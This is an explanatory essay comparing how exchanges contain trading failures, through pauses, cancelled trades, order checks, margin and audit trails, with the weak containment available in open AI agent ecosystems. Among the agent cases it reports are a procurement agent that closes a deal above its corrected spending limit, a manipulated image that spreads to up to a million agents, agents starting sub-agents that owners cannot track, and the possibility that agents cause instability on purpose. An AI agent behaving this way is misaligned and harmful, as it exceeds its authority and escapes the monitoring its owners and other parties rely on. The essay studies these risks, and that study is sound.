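# How exchanges contain trading glitches, and whether open AI agent ecosystems could do the same

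## What exchanges and open agent ecosystems are

An exchange is a venue whose operator matches buy and sell orders under one rulebook and can halt trading. Examples are the New York Stock Exchange and, for futures, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. An open agent ecosystem is newer and has no central venue. It consists of AI agents that belong to many owners and act through public infrastructure (email, websites, code repositories, payment services) that no single party governs. In both, software acts faster than the people responsible for it can follow, and one program's mistake can set off others. Exchanges have decades of practice in limiting such accidents, and a single order passes through most of the safeguards they use.

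### One share order

Suppose a saver wants to buy 100 shares in a company for up to $20 each. Her order is an instruction with a few fixed fields: the instrument, the side (buy or sell), the quantity and the price. She can submit, change or cancel it, and traders can do little else on an exchange. This narrow action space lets a machine check an order without understanding why anyone placed it.

The order goes first to her broker, a firm with the right to send orders to the exchange. The broker's software runs pre-trade checks, automatic tests that an order must pass before it reaches the exchange. It checks that her account holds $2,000 and that the price is close to the last one traded. If she has typed 100,000 shares instead of 100, the software finds that the order would cost $2 million, more than her balance, and rejects it.

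At the exchange, a computer ranks her order against others, usually by price and then by time of arrival, and pairs it with a seller's. The company that runs this computer is an operator, meaning a party with the authority and the technical means to stop activity on a shared system. Its authority comes from a rulebook that binds every member firm, and it has the technical means because every order on the venue passes through its machines. It can suspend one share, cut off one broker or close the whole venue. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses or slows activity automatically when a set threshold is crossed. Many rulebooks also let the operator cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices. The operator's power covers only its own venue. More than a dozen American exchanges trade the same large companies' shares, and a halt on one leaves the rest open unless common rules bind them all.

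The broker and the exchange each record the order as it passes through them. Together, these records form a time-stamped audit trail that investigators can use to trace each action to the party that took it.

After the trade, the saver and the seller usually wait a business day or two for settlement, when the shares and money change hands, and either could default in between. A clearing house therefore stands between buyer and seller and pays if one of them defaults. To fund this, each member firm posts margin in advance, which is collateral against possible losses on its open positions, and contributes to a default fund, which covers losses larger than a defaulter's margin. If a member collapses owing $50 million, the clearing house first uses the firm's $35 million of margin and then its $5 million contribution to the fund. The clearing house's own capital and the surviving members' contributions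 cover the last $10 million. Regulators also require brokers to hold a minimum of their own money, which doesn't prevent mistakes but determines in advance who pays for them.

### Agents, and who governs them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and act repeatedly towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes how agents work. If a user asks an agent to change a flight, the model produces a plan and a first action, such as a search on the airline's website. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the search and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next action. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. Chess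 engines and self-driving cars also run loops like this, but a language model can run one for almost any task that a person can put into words.

An agent's action has no fixed fields. An email can contain an offer, a password or an instruction to another person's agent, so software that screens it has to interpret the text, whereas a pre-trade check only compares two numbers. The list of possible actions also changes, because an agent can find a new tool in a public directory and start using it mid-task. Other agents increasingly write those tools. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents in a common format. That work found that the proportion of servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

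The Australian report's main contribution is a set of three tiers, defined by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. For example, a company whose help-desk agents sort tickets and reset passwords can read all their logs, withdraw their permissions and switch them off.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party. Each organisation controls its own agents but not the others'. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that sends a procurement agent into an online marketplace with authority to spend $20,000. Days into the negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the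 start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company cannot undo the purchase by itself, but it can use the marketplace's dispute process.

Open environments have no marketplace where agents can go to trade. Agents meet unknown counterparties on infrastructure that none of their owners controls, so it is sensible for them to start from distrust. The order that exists comes from what the report calls polycentric governance, in which only some participants voluntarily adopt common standards. Agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework from January 2026, already deal with customer-service systems on the open web in this way.

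An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of what they can do. Most companies have not chosen the open tier. In consultations with a selection of firms up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found mainly internal productivity agents and tightly restricted customer-facing ones, and few systems of deliberately connected agents. Consumers, who don't need a compliance department's approval, have moved into the open tier faster.

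Applied to markets, the scheme puts an exchange in the federated tier, since rival firms with conflicting interests share one rulebook and one mediator. Comparing exchanges with "AI agents" in general is therefore too loose. A marketplace that admits agents under its own terms already looks much like an exchange, and the hard case is the open tier.

That tier lacks what Reid and colleagues call a "convening authority", a central party with the standing to make agents carry identities, enforce a shutdown across deployments, keep communication between agents readable to humans, or otherwise set rules for the whole population. The problem is more a lack of authority than of technology. Engineers have mature standards for digital credentials, and anyone may set up a registry, but nobody can oblige the owner of a self-hosted agent to join it. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security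 researchers counted more than 1.5 million agents but could establish only about 17,000 human principals, the people on whose authority the agents act.

Compulsion may not always be necessary. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates behind secure web connections and became near-universal because it was free and automatic. No such issuer exists for agent identities, and none of the candidates has both the standing and the funding to become one.

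### The five tasks of containment

In later sections, containment means keeping a failure bounded. It involves five tasks: detecting the failure, stopping it, limiting the loss, reversing what can be reversed, and reconstructing what happened. An exchange assigns each task to someone, but in an open agent ecosystem it is often unclear who would be responsible.

Someone has to notice a failure while there is still time to act. In a market, price is an unusually good signal because everyone can see it and a circuit breaker can measure it. Agents that send emails and edit code have no shared measure like this. Even a firm that monitors its own agents perfectly can miss a pattern that runs across fifty firms, a problem that Reid and colleagues call the population-scale monitoring gap.

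Stopping a system takes the authority to halt it and the ability to reach all of its parts. The operator of an exchange has both on its own venue. An agent's owner can shut down the agent, but *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that agents can start other agents to do part of the work. Intervention may have to extend to those agents too, and the paper says there are no methods for determining when an agent has created one.

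Limiting the loss means both capping the damage and having money to pay for whatever damage occurs. On an exchange, pre-trade checks cap the damage, while margin and the default fund provide the money. An agent's owner can also cap the damage by limiting the agent's spending or the number of actions it takes per hour. But an owner who caps his agent's budget at $500 has not set aside $500 to compensate a stranger whose files the agent deletes.

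Actions are easier to reverse in markets than almost anywhere else. The operator can cancel a trade, and even if it refuses, someone who bought shares by mistake can sell them again and lose only the difference in price. Agents' actions vary a great deal in how reversible they are. A repository keeps old versions of code and a shop may accept a return, but nobody can take back confidential data once another company's agent has it. Reid and colleagues use the term "cross-boundary irreversibility" for the general condition in which an action has crossed into another organisation, the first organisation cannot undo it alone, and any recourse runs at human or legal speed.

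To reconstruct an event afterwards, investigators need to match records kept by different parties. They can do this on an exchange because the same order appears in both the broker's files and the exchange operator's. When two companies' agents deal with each other, both companies may keep excellent logs but have no common identifier for matching them.

Some of these tasks can go well in an event while others go badly. For example, investigators may reconstruct a disaster in detail even though nobody stopped it. A crash may also end by itself before anyone acts. The damage is then limited, but nobody contained the crash, and the next one may not end by itself.

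### The flash-crash comparison

In a flash crash, prices collapse and rebound within minutes. The best-known one, on 6 May 2010, briefly erased about $1 trillion from the value of American shares, and writers on AI agents often cite it.

In January 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* mentioned destabilising feedback loops among agents in half a sentence, citing the trading algorithms of 2010 as the precedent. A year later, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) developed the argument in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as part of its input, as when one program's sale lowers the price to which the next program responds. Flash crashes are faster than other runaway processes, such as arms races. Competition pushes traders to use programs much faster than their human overseers, who then cannot react when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues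 infer that systems with more fast-moving agents may have more instability of this kind. Synchronisation is a second route to instability. If a vast number of seemingly different agents run on a handful of AI models, all of them may make the same move at once. Hammond and colleagues also note that later studies found that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the 2010 crash but did not cause it.

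Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) extend this case to autonomous agents in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. They expect these agents to have more flexible ways than trading algorithms to exploit an unstable moment, and suggest that agents might even cause one strategically. This is a conjecture, and the experiments they cite on cascades are about the spread of malicious content rather than market instability. Gu and colleagues, for instance, showed in 2024 that a single manipulated image could infect up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the size of the population. This is closer to a computer worm than to a wave of selling. A pause can help a market by letting buyers return, but it does not remove a hostile instruction from an agent's memory.

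*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 article by another writer on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, presents the widest version. It opens with a fictional disaster in July 2028. A bug at an internet provider leads companies' agents to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Firms then fall back on their own machines, and the extra demand for electricity leads the utilities' agents to impose blackouts. The point is that agents might each do exactly what they should and still produce something like a flash crash across all networked systems. The story doesn't show how likely this is, but it identifies the links between industries along which a failure would have to spread, and a sceptic could check each one.

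*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control over AI, because markets spent years handing trading to machines before collapsing in minutes. It also notes that prices rebounded in less than half an hour and that nobody died.

Those last two facts expose a gap in the comparison, which treats two claims as one. It assumes both that agents could produce cascades like those in markets and that such cascades would stay as bounded as the ones in markets have been.

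The case for the first is fairly good. The mechanism needs many fast actors that respond to one another or to a common signal, and it isn't specific to shares. Reid and colleagues describe how it might work in retail energy. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a large population of consumer agents switches to it at once. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all switch to the next supplier. But this reasoning is still mostly speculative, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they are anticipating threats that few people have yet observed in practice.

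The fact that exchanges can contain trading glitches does not settle whether open agent ecosystems could do the same. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulation could enforce pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, once a system crosses certain thresholds. They cite the 2010 trading halt, which somebody had the power to impose. Reid and colleagues list circuit breakers across a whole population of agents among the controls for the federated tier, where a framework exists to run them. They regard the same idea as an unsolved problem for the open tier, because a halt would have to work across platforms that no single operator runs, and it is unclear what legal cover an operator would have for the interruption. Prices can also return to their earlier levels, whereas a parcel delivery or a password leak cannot be undone.

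However, a failure needs connections to spread, and agents that book flights may have little to do with agents that repair code. This loose coupling could keep a failure small even without an operator. At first sight, the 2010 crash could support either the view that an operator is needed or the view that a market can recover without one, because an exchange paused trading and buyers returned within minutes. If the pause caused the recovery, open agent ecosystems lack the mechanism that saved the market, but that lack may matter much less if the buyers would have returned anyway.

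## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and what stopped it

That argument depends on a trading halt that lasted five seconds and covered a single product, the E-Mini S&P 500. This is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), while the companies' shares trade on many venues. On 6 May 2010, much the same shock therefore hit a market with one operator and a market with several.

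The American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs' final account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

### A sale that ran out of buyers

Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was down about 2.5%. Standing orders to buy the E-Mini had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the final report.

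At 2:32 a fund manager began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The regulators did not name the firm, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The firm had made a trade at least this large within the previous year, but that one used both manual and automated orders and took five hours. This time the firm used a program that set its sales at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The program finished in about twenty minutes.

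Volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy, so a seemingly cautious rule like this can sell more than the market can absorb. Suppose that 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If the firms that bought those 900 trade them back and forth among themselves, volume may rise to 20,000. The program then sells 1,800, although no investor wants any more contracts than before.

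The investigators found that many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. According to FOW, these firms built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce it. Meanwhile, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of all volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. Other firms bought the cheap futures and at once sold shares, or units of a fund that tracks the same index, to profit from the difference in price. These trades spread the fall to the share market.

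In the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%, bringing the E-Mini's loss to 5% in four and a half minutes. Standing orders to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The regulators' staffs suggested that longer-term buyers were unable or unwilling to step in because prices were moving too fast.

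### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 CME's computers stopped trading in the contract. CME calls the mechanism Stop Logic, after the stop-loss orders it guards against. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell at whatever price a buyer will pay if the market price falls to a chosen level. If many traders have chosen similar levels, one sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

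According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the software identifies the stop orders that the last traded price would trigger and calculates how far the price would move if all of them executed. If the move would exceed a set limit, the software pauses trading before the orders can execute. For the E-Mini, the limit was six points in either direction, a little over half a percent at that day's prices.

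Trading paused because the orders already in the queue would have pushed the price down further, not because the contract had already lost 5%. CME could calculate that further fall because the orders were on its own machines, and could prevent it because the E-Mini traded nowhere else. The same short rule covered both detecting the failure and stopping it, and no official had to make a decision.

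During the five-second pause, CME matched no trades, but traders could still submit and cancel orders. Buyers now had a fixed price instead of a moving one, and bids could accumulate without sellers immediately filling them. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, though hardly enough for a person to reconsider. In their final report, the CFTC and SEC concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset their parameters. When trading resumed, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying. The price steadied and then rose.

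### The share market had several brakes

Shares kept falling. The SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), reports in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the Dow reached its low at 2:47, more than a minute after the pause in Chicago. It had dropped 573 points in five minutes and was 9.16% below the previous day's close. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. American markets had a market-wide circuit breaker, but a 9.16% fall was too small to trigger it.

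Some individual shares fell much further than the index. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the Dow, fell by about 36%. Another share opened and closed above $40 but traded at one point for a penny. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their price at 2:40. In the rest, buyers sometimes disappeared altogether, leaving only "stub quotes", which are offers to buy or sell at absurd prices that firms post only to satisfy a duty to quote continuously. An automatic order to sell at the best available price could therefore sell at a penny, and some buyers paid $100,000 a share.

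Some venues tried to slow trading. The New York Stock Exchange had "liquidity replenishment points", which switched a share from automatic trading to a slower auction run by a person when its price moved too far. But brokers could send the same orders to venues that were still trading automatically, where there might be even fewer buyers. Schapiro reported that some thought the slow mode had drained buyers from the wider market, while others thought it had attracted buyers who absorbed part of the selling. Similar questions arise about later shocks in Treasury bonds and sterling, which also traded across several venues.

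The connections between exchanges were also weaker than usual. An exchange normally has to send an order elsewhere if another exchange shows a better price. An exception called self-help applies if the other exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Shortly before the steepest fall, Nasdaq and a sister exchange declared self-help against NYSE Arca and stopped sending it orders. NYSE Arca denied having any problem that justified this.

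Arca was the main listing venue for almost all exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share, and these funds made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. This suggests, but doesn't show, that self-help caused the damage. Funds that held bonds generally avoided severe falls, which points towards trouble in the underlying shares. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the routing obligation itself, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). If the proposal goes through, exchanges will no longer need a self-help exception.

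Trading firms also had their own safeguards, which may have done more harm than the exchanges' rules. When prices moved sharply, many firms' systems shut down automatically and left people to decide what to do next. According to FOW's account of the final report, traders wondered whether the prices were data errors, whether their losses would breach internal limits, and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some then offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and some stopped bidding. Wholesale firms, which normally fill many small investors' orders themselves, sent those orders to the exchanges instead, where they competed for the few remaining buyers.

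Switching off its own trading program was prudent for any one firm, and Schapiro accepted that firms that did so may have acted properly under the rules of the time. But while a CME pause stops buyers and sellers together, a firm that switches off its program withdraws its bids while everyone else's sell orders keep arriving. If enough firms do this at once, their safeguards deepen the fall. Owners of AI agents are mainly limited to the same kind of safeguard, shutting down their own agents. This may protect the owner but leave other people's agents without a counterparty they rely on.

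Regulators then gave shares a safeguard closer to the E-Mini's. In a trial that began on 10 June 2010, if the price of any S&P 500 share moved 10% within five minutes, every American venue stopped trading it for five minutes. In September they extended the trial to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds. The venues kept separate operators, but the exchanges agreed on a common threshold and bound themselves to act on it together, which is what Reid and colleagues mean by federated governance.

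### Did the pause end the crash?

Regulators came close to crediting Stop Logic, which paused trading for five seconds, with ending the crash. In slides for a meeting on 24 May, SEC and CFTC (2010) staff described the rebound as beginning with Stop Logic. The evidence is mostly timing, since the price fell for several minutes before the pause and rose after it.

The market began to recover while the large seller was still selling. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and carried on until 2:51. By subtraction, it sold about 40,000 more in those six minutes, over half the total, mostly into a rising market and at more than twice its earlier pace. The market could evidently absorb the sale once buyers were present. Nobody disabled the program that had set off the fall, so the pause did not work by stopping it.

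The possibility that buyers would have returned anyway is harder to dismiss. No news justified a 5% fall in four minutes, so the contract was a bargain for anyone willing to trust the price. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Stop Logic acts only when the price is about to plunge, and a pause near an extreme will often come just before a rebound even if it has no effect. The software had also paused the E-Mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, under conditions the CFTC and SEC called similar. A better test would compare all such pauses with occasions when the price stopped just short of the trigger.

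Shares offer a rough comparison, since they also recovered, without a market-wide halt. The share indexes prove little, because traders were watching the E-Mini and buying shares as it rose. The individual shares that had lost nearly all their buyers are better evidence. Their crisis began at about 2:45, as the E-Mini was starting to recover, and was mostly over by 3:00. They recovered more slowly than the E-Mini, and only after some of them had traded for pennies. Part of that difference must come from the products themselves, because the E-Mini is among the most heavily traded contracts in the world and a small exchange-traded fund can lose its buyers much more easily.

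Much smaller crashes are common, and they give some idea of how prices behave when nobody intervenes. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, looked for them in 100 heavily traded American shares. They counted any run of more than ten trades that moved a price by over 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 runs were in American Airlines shares on a single day. A 0.8% move is far too small to trip a 10% breaker, so most of these runs presumably ended without one.

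They then measured how much of each move the price had recovered after a given number of trades:

recovery ratio = (price at the end of the move − price now) / (price at the end of the move − price at the start)

If a share drops from $100 to $99 and then trades at $99.80, it has regained four-fifths of the loss, so the ratio is 0.8. A few prices bounced back after a single trade, but most at first stayed where the crash had left them. Within 50 to 100 trades, it was usually clear whether a share would recover almost completely or only in part.

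This suggests that falls often stop by themselves, as sceptics of the pause would expect, but that prices don't always recover fully. Henrichs and colleagues also found that these events tend to happen when few orders are standing in the market. They think a gap in the orders is enough, and that it matters little whether a person or a program trades into it. That fits 2010, when the E-Mini's price fell fastest as its buy orders ran out. But a one-second move in a single share is very different from a fall across the entire market, so the comparison can't show what would have happened at 2:45:33.

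In a reply that the blog post *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010) reproduces in part, CME raised a different objection to the official account. It denied that trading in the E-Mini had caused the crash, and described the 75,000 contracts as genuine hedging by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio. CME makes money from E-Mini trading, so it had a reason to look for causes elsewhere. The regulators had a stake too, because they had introduced pauses for shares months before their final report endorsed the idea. But the dispute is about what started the fall, and even if CME was right about that, the pause would be no less useful.

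Given how the software works, the pause very probably kept the queued stop orders from pushing the futures price lower. It probably also made the rebound come sooner. The evidence that the market would not have recovered without it is much weaker. The operator demonstrably stopped the fall earlier, which matters most where the damage done during a fall is permanent. In a market, some of that damage is not permanent.

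### Cancelled trades, and trades left standing

After the close, officials from the share exchanges agreed on a common standard for undoing the worst trades. They cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. According to the CFTC and SEC, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Schapiro put the number of securities at 326. Several options exchanges also cancelled trades the next day.

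The exchanges could cancel the trades because their rules already allowed this for "clearly erroneous" trades, and because the trades had not yet settled. Someone who had bought shares for a penny did not yet have them, so no one had to trace the shares through later owners or persuade anyone to return them.

Any threshold like this is harsh on sellers whose losses fall just short of it. Two savers might each have held a share worth $40 at 2:40, with stop orders that sold during the fall. If one sold at $15, 62.5% below the earlier price, her sale was cancelled and she got her share back. If the other sold at $17, 57.5% below, his sale stood, even though the share may have been back near $40 within minutes. Many sellers were in his position. More than 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices, but that leaves up to about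 40 million shares that didn't, and the cancellations covered only the most extreme of those trades.

The chance that trades would be cancelled had also made matters worse during the crash. A firm that buys a collapsing share often sells something similar at the same moment to limit its risk. If an exchange later cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm is left with a bet it never meant to make. Traders told the investigators that this possibility was one of their reasons for withdrawing, although their buying could have prevented the bad trades. Many also complained that the exchanges had chosen the 60% line by an opaque process. CME had reduced this problem in the E-Mini by setting a "no bust" range in advance, within which trades would stand. In September 2010 the share exchanges introduced clearer rules on cancellations.

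Neither pauses nor cancellations replace margin and default funds, which mattered far more when HanMag Securities failed in 2013.

### Reconstructing twenty minutes

Investigators made quick progress on the futures side. The CFTC already received daily trade and position data from the exchanges and brokers it regulates. Shortly after the close on 6 May, its staff formally demanded information from the ten traders with the largest E-Mini positions. About 250 firms had processed E-Mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2:00 and 3:00, and the staff concentrated on the ten largest holders on each side. Nearly all had both bought and sold. One account had only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51, and its trades made up about 9% of the volume in that period. The preliminary report's note on this account cites testimony that CFTC chairman Gary Gensler gave to Congress on 11 May, five days after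 the crash.

The preliminary report came out on 18 May, only twelve days after the crash, as Schapiro and Gensler (2010) noted in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*. The final report followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The same data allowed economists to test the popular belief that high-frequency traders had caused the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), compared 6 May with the three days before it and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. These firms had always bought small amounts and quickly sold them again, but that afternoon there were too few other buyers. Andrei Kirilenko was at the CFTC when the work began, and the team could follow individual accounts through the E-Mini's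 audit trail. Without records linking each trade to an account, nobody could have separated a change in these firms' behaviour from a change in the market around them.

Even with a good record, investigators do not find everything at once. Neither official report mentioned Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London. In 2015 American authorities charged him with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, on 6 May 2010 and other days.

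The share market was much harder to reconstruct. Exchanges had recorded their own orders in detail, but the CFTC and SEC found that data collection across venues and firms was neither standardised nor fully automated. Staff had to gather files from each source, check them and fit them together. There were more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2:00 and 3:00 alone. Schapiro told the Senate two weeks after the crash that the SEC still needed data from brokers to help link trades to particular accounts. She contrasted this with the crash of 1987, when investigators could concentrate on one or two markets. By 2010 an order in one share could set off programs in other shares and other venues within milliseconds.

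The SEC's solution was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database to which exchanges and brokers report their orders and trades in American shares and options. The SEC adopted Rule 613, which requires the database, in 2012. The database now exists, but it has been expensive and contentious. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), a summary of an SEC notice, gives a 2016 estimate that running it would cost $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million after cuts.

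Those cuts have left less information in the database. In March 2026 the SEC approved keeping data for less time and processing it less, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Brokers also no longer report customers' personal details to the database, so investigators will presumably have to ask the broker for the name behind an account. In April the SEC (2026) opened a review of the whole system, citing privacy, civil liberties and cybersecurity as well as cost.

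Who should pay for the database has been just as hard to settle. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* recounts that the exchanges funded it and often passed the cost on to brokers, until Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, won a lawsuit over the arrangement in 2025. In August 2026 the SEC's chairman, Atkins, told the exchanges that he wanted the agency to take charge. In his letter, included in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (Atkins, 2026), he instructed staff to draft a replacement for Rule 613 under which firms would report directly to the SEC or a body it chooses, using the existing technology. He also asked them to consider paying for the system from public funds or transaction fees. The change would probably not be complete until late 2027.

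More than sixteen years after the crash, American share trading has a common record but no settled way to run or fund it. The SEC can already compel the firms that report to the record.

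## HanMag Securities in 2013: order checks and clearing-house capital

In December 2013, a trading program at HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, lost more than twice the firm's equity in under two and a half minutes. The exchange paid everyone on the other side of the trades, HanMag went bankrupt, and rival brokers covered most of the cost. The failure tested two safeguards around a single firm, checks on its orders before they reach the exchange and money to cover its losses afterwards, whereas the pause and cancelled trades of 2010 protected a whole market.

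### A zero in place of 365

HanMag traded options on the KOSPI 200, an index of large Korean companies. An option gives its owner the right to buy something at a fixed price (a call) or to sell it at a fixed price (a put). HanMag had licensed its trading software from a vendor, and one of the vendor's employees entered the settings. One setting, used to calculate the interest rate, should have been the option's remaining days divided by 365. According to the Supreme Court of Korea (2023), which later ruled on the trades, the employee entered a zero instead of 365 before the market opened on 12 December.

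The software normally used the interest rate, the level of the index and other figures to set a highest price at which it would buy and a lowest price at which it would sell. Within those limits, it used the latest trades and other traders' best orders to find trades that looked profitable, and sent orders for them. According to HanMag's bankruptcy trustee, the mistake left the software with no limits, so it just followed other people's prices. The limits served as a price check, but they depended on the same setting as the rest of the program, so the mistake disabled the check when it was needed.

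The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*, a report on the judgments, gives an example. Just after the open, traders could sell one call option at 32.5 points or buy it at 34.55, but HanMag's program sent orders to sell it at 0.51 and buy it at 62.65. A sell order at 0.51 goes first to the highest bidder, so it trades near 32.5 while ordinary bids last. Once a program has used those up, it sells to anyone who has bid far less. Cassia Capital, a Singapore-based fund, had left many such orders.

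HanMag made 39,000 loss-making trades in 2 minutes and 23 seconds, or about 270 a second, according to figures that Korea Exchange (KRX) executive Sang Uk Park gave at a conference in Seoul, reported in PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025). The trades lost about 46.2 billion won (roughly $44 million) in total. The average loss was only 1.2 million won (a little over $1,100) per trade, so most may not have looked alarmingly large. HanMag had 20 billion won of equity, according to NYIF's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*. If the losses built up evenly, they wiped out that equity in about a minute.

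### The most that an order can cost

A limit order is an instruction to trade only at a stated price or better. If a trader sends a limit order to buy 10,000 shares at $50, the most she can spend is 10,000 × $50 = $500,000. This is also the most she can lose, even if the company collapses. A computer can calculate this amount by multiplying the order's price by its quantity, and can reject the order if the amount exceeds her trading limit.

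Besides checking each order, the software needs to keep a running total of what the trader has already bought and what her unfilled orders could still buy. Even with a limit of $500,000 per order, a faulty program could commit $100 million by sending the same $500,000 order 200 times. HanMag's losses came from thousands of small trades, which only a running total catches.

The $500,000 ceiling also applies only to buying. Suppose the trader sells short, borrowing 10,000 shares and selling them at $50 in the hope of buying them back for less. She receives $500,000 but still has to return the shares. If the price rises to $120, buying them back costs $1.2 million and she loses $700,000, which is more than the order was worth. Her potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no upper limit.

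The gap can be much wider for someone who sells a call option. If the share price ends above the price at which the option's owner may buy (the exercise price), the seller's loss is:

loss = number of shares × (share price − exercise price − price received for the option)

Suppose a trader sells the right to buy 10,000 shares at $55 and receives $1 per share, so the order is worth $10,000. If the shares rise to $80, he loses 10,000 × (80 − 55 − 1) = $240,000, which is 24 times the order's value.

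The amount a short seller or an option seller might lose can't be calculated from the order's fields, because it depends on later prices. The clearing house therefore estimates how far the price could move before someone can close the position, and requires matching collateral, called margin. Because the margin requirement is a forecast, it can be wrong, unlike an order's value, which is simply price times quantity.

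Some AI agent actions, such as card payments, resemble the share purchase because they have a fixed amount that software can compare with a limit. An email has no such amount.

### Who has to check, and who can switch off

In the United States, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give their clients such access. Their systems must reject orders that would take the client or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely on checks in the client's software. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a broker that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012.

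The European Union's rules are more specific about runaway programs. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to cap the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also count how often a strategy has run, and after a set number of repetitions the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms also need a kill function that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every venue where they trade. To use it selectively, a firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order.

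Korean brokers already had a duty in 2013 to check orders before sending them, and the Supreme Court counted HanMag's failure to do so against it. Korea Exchange's *알고리즘거래 위험관리 가이드라인* (2014), a guideline on the risks of algorithmic trading published that November, made it clearer what brokers had to do in practice. It recommends that they limit both the value and the quantity of orders, and that their systems automatically reject anything above those limits. The exchange's reason is that algorithms split trades into many small orders within a short time, so staff cannot realistically cancel them by hand. The guideline also recommends that brokers keep a record of every breach for ten years, and restrict a new program to small orders on its first day and for some time afterwards. The exchange judged that most of Korea's recent accidents with algorithms would have been avoided, or would have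 cost far less, if firms had had thorough internal controls.

The guideline also describes a kill switch at the exchange. If a broker reports a malfunction, KRX cancels all unfilled orders from the affected account and accepts no new ones. This helps when the broker has lost control of its own machines, but someone at the broker must first notice the problem and ask. According to Park, HanMag was one of the few participants without an automatic kill switch of its own. Its system still shut down after 143 seconds, presumably because a person intervened. That was quick for a person but already too late, and no kill switch can undo an order that has been filled.

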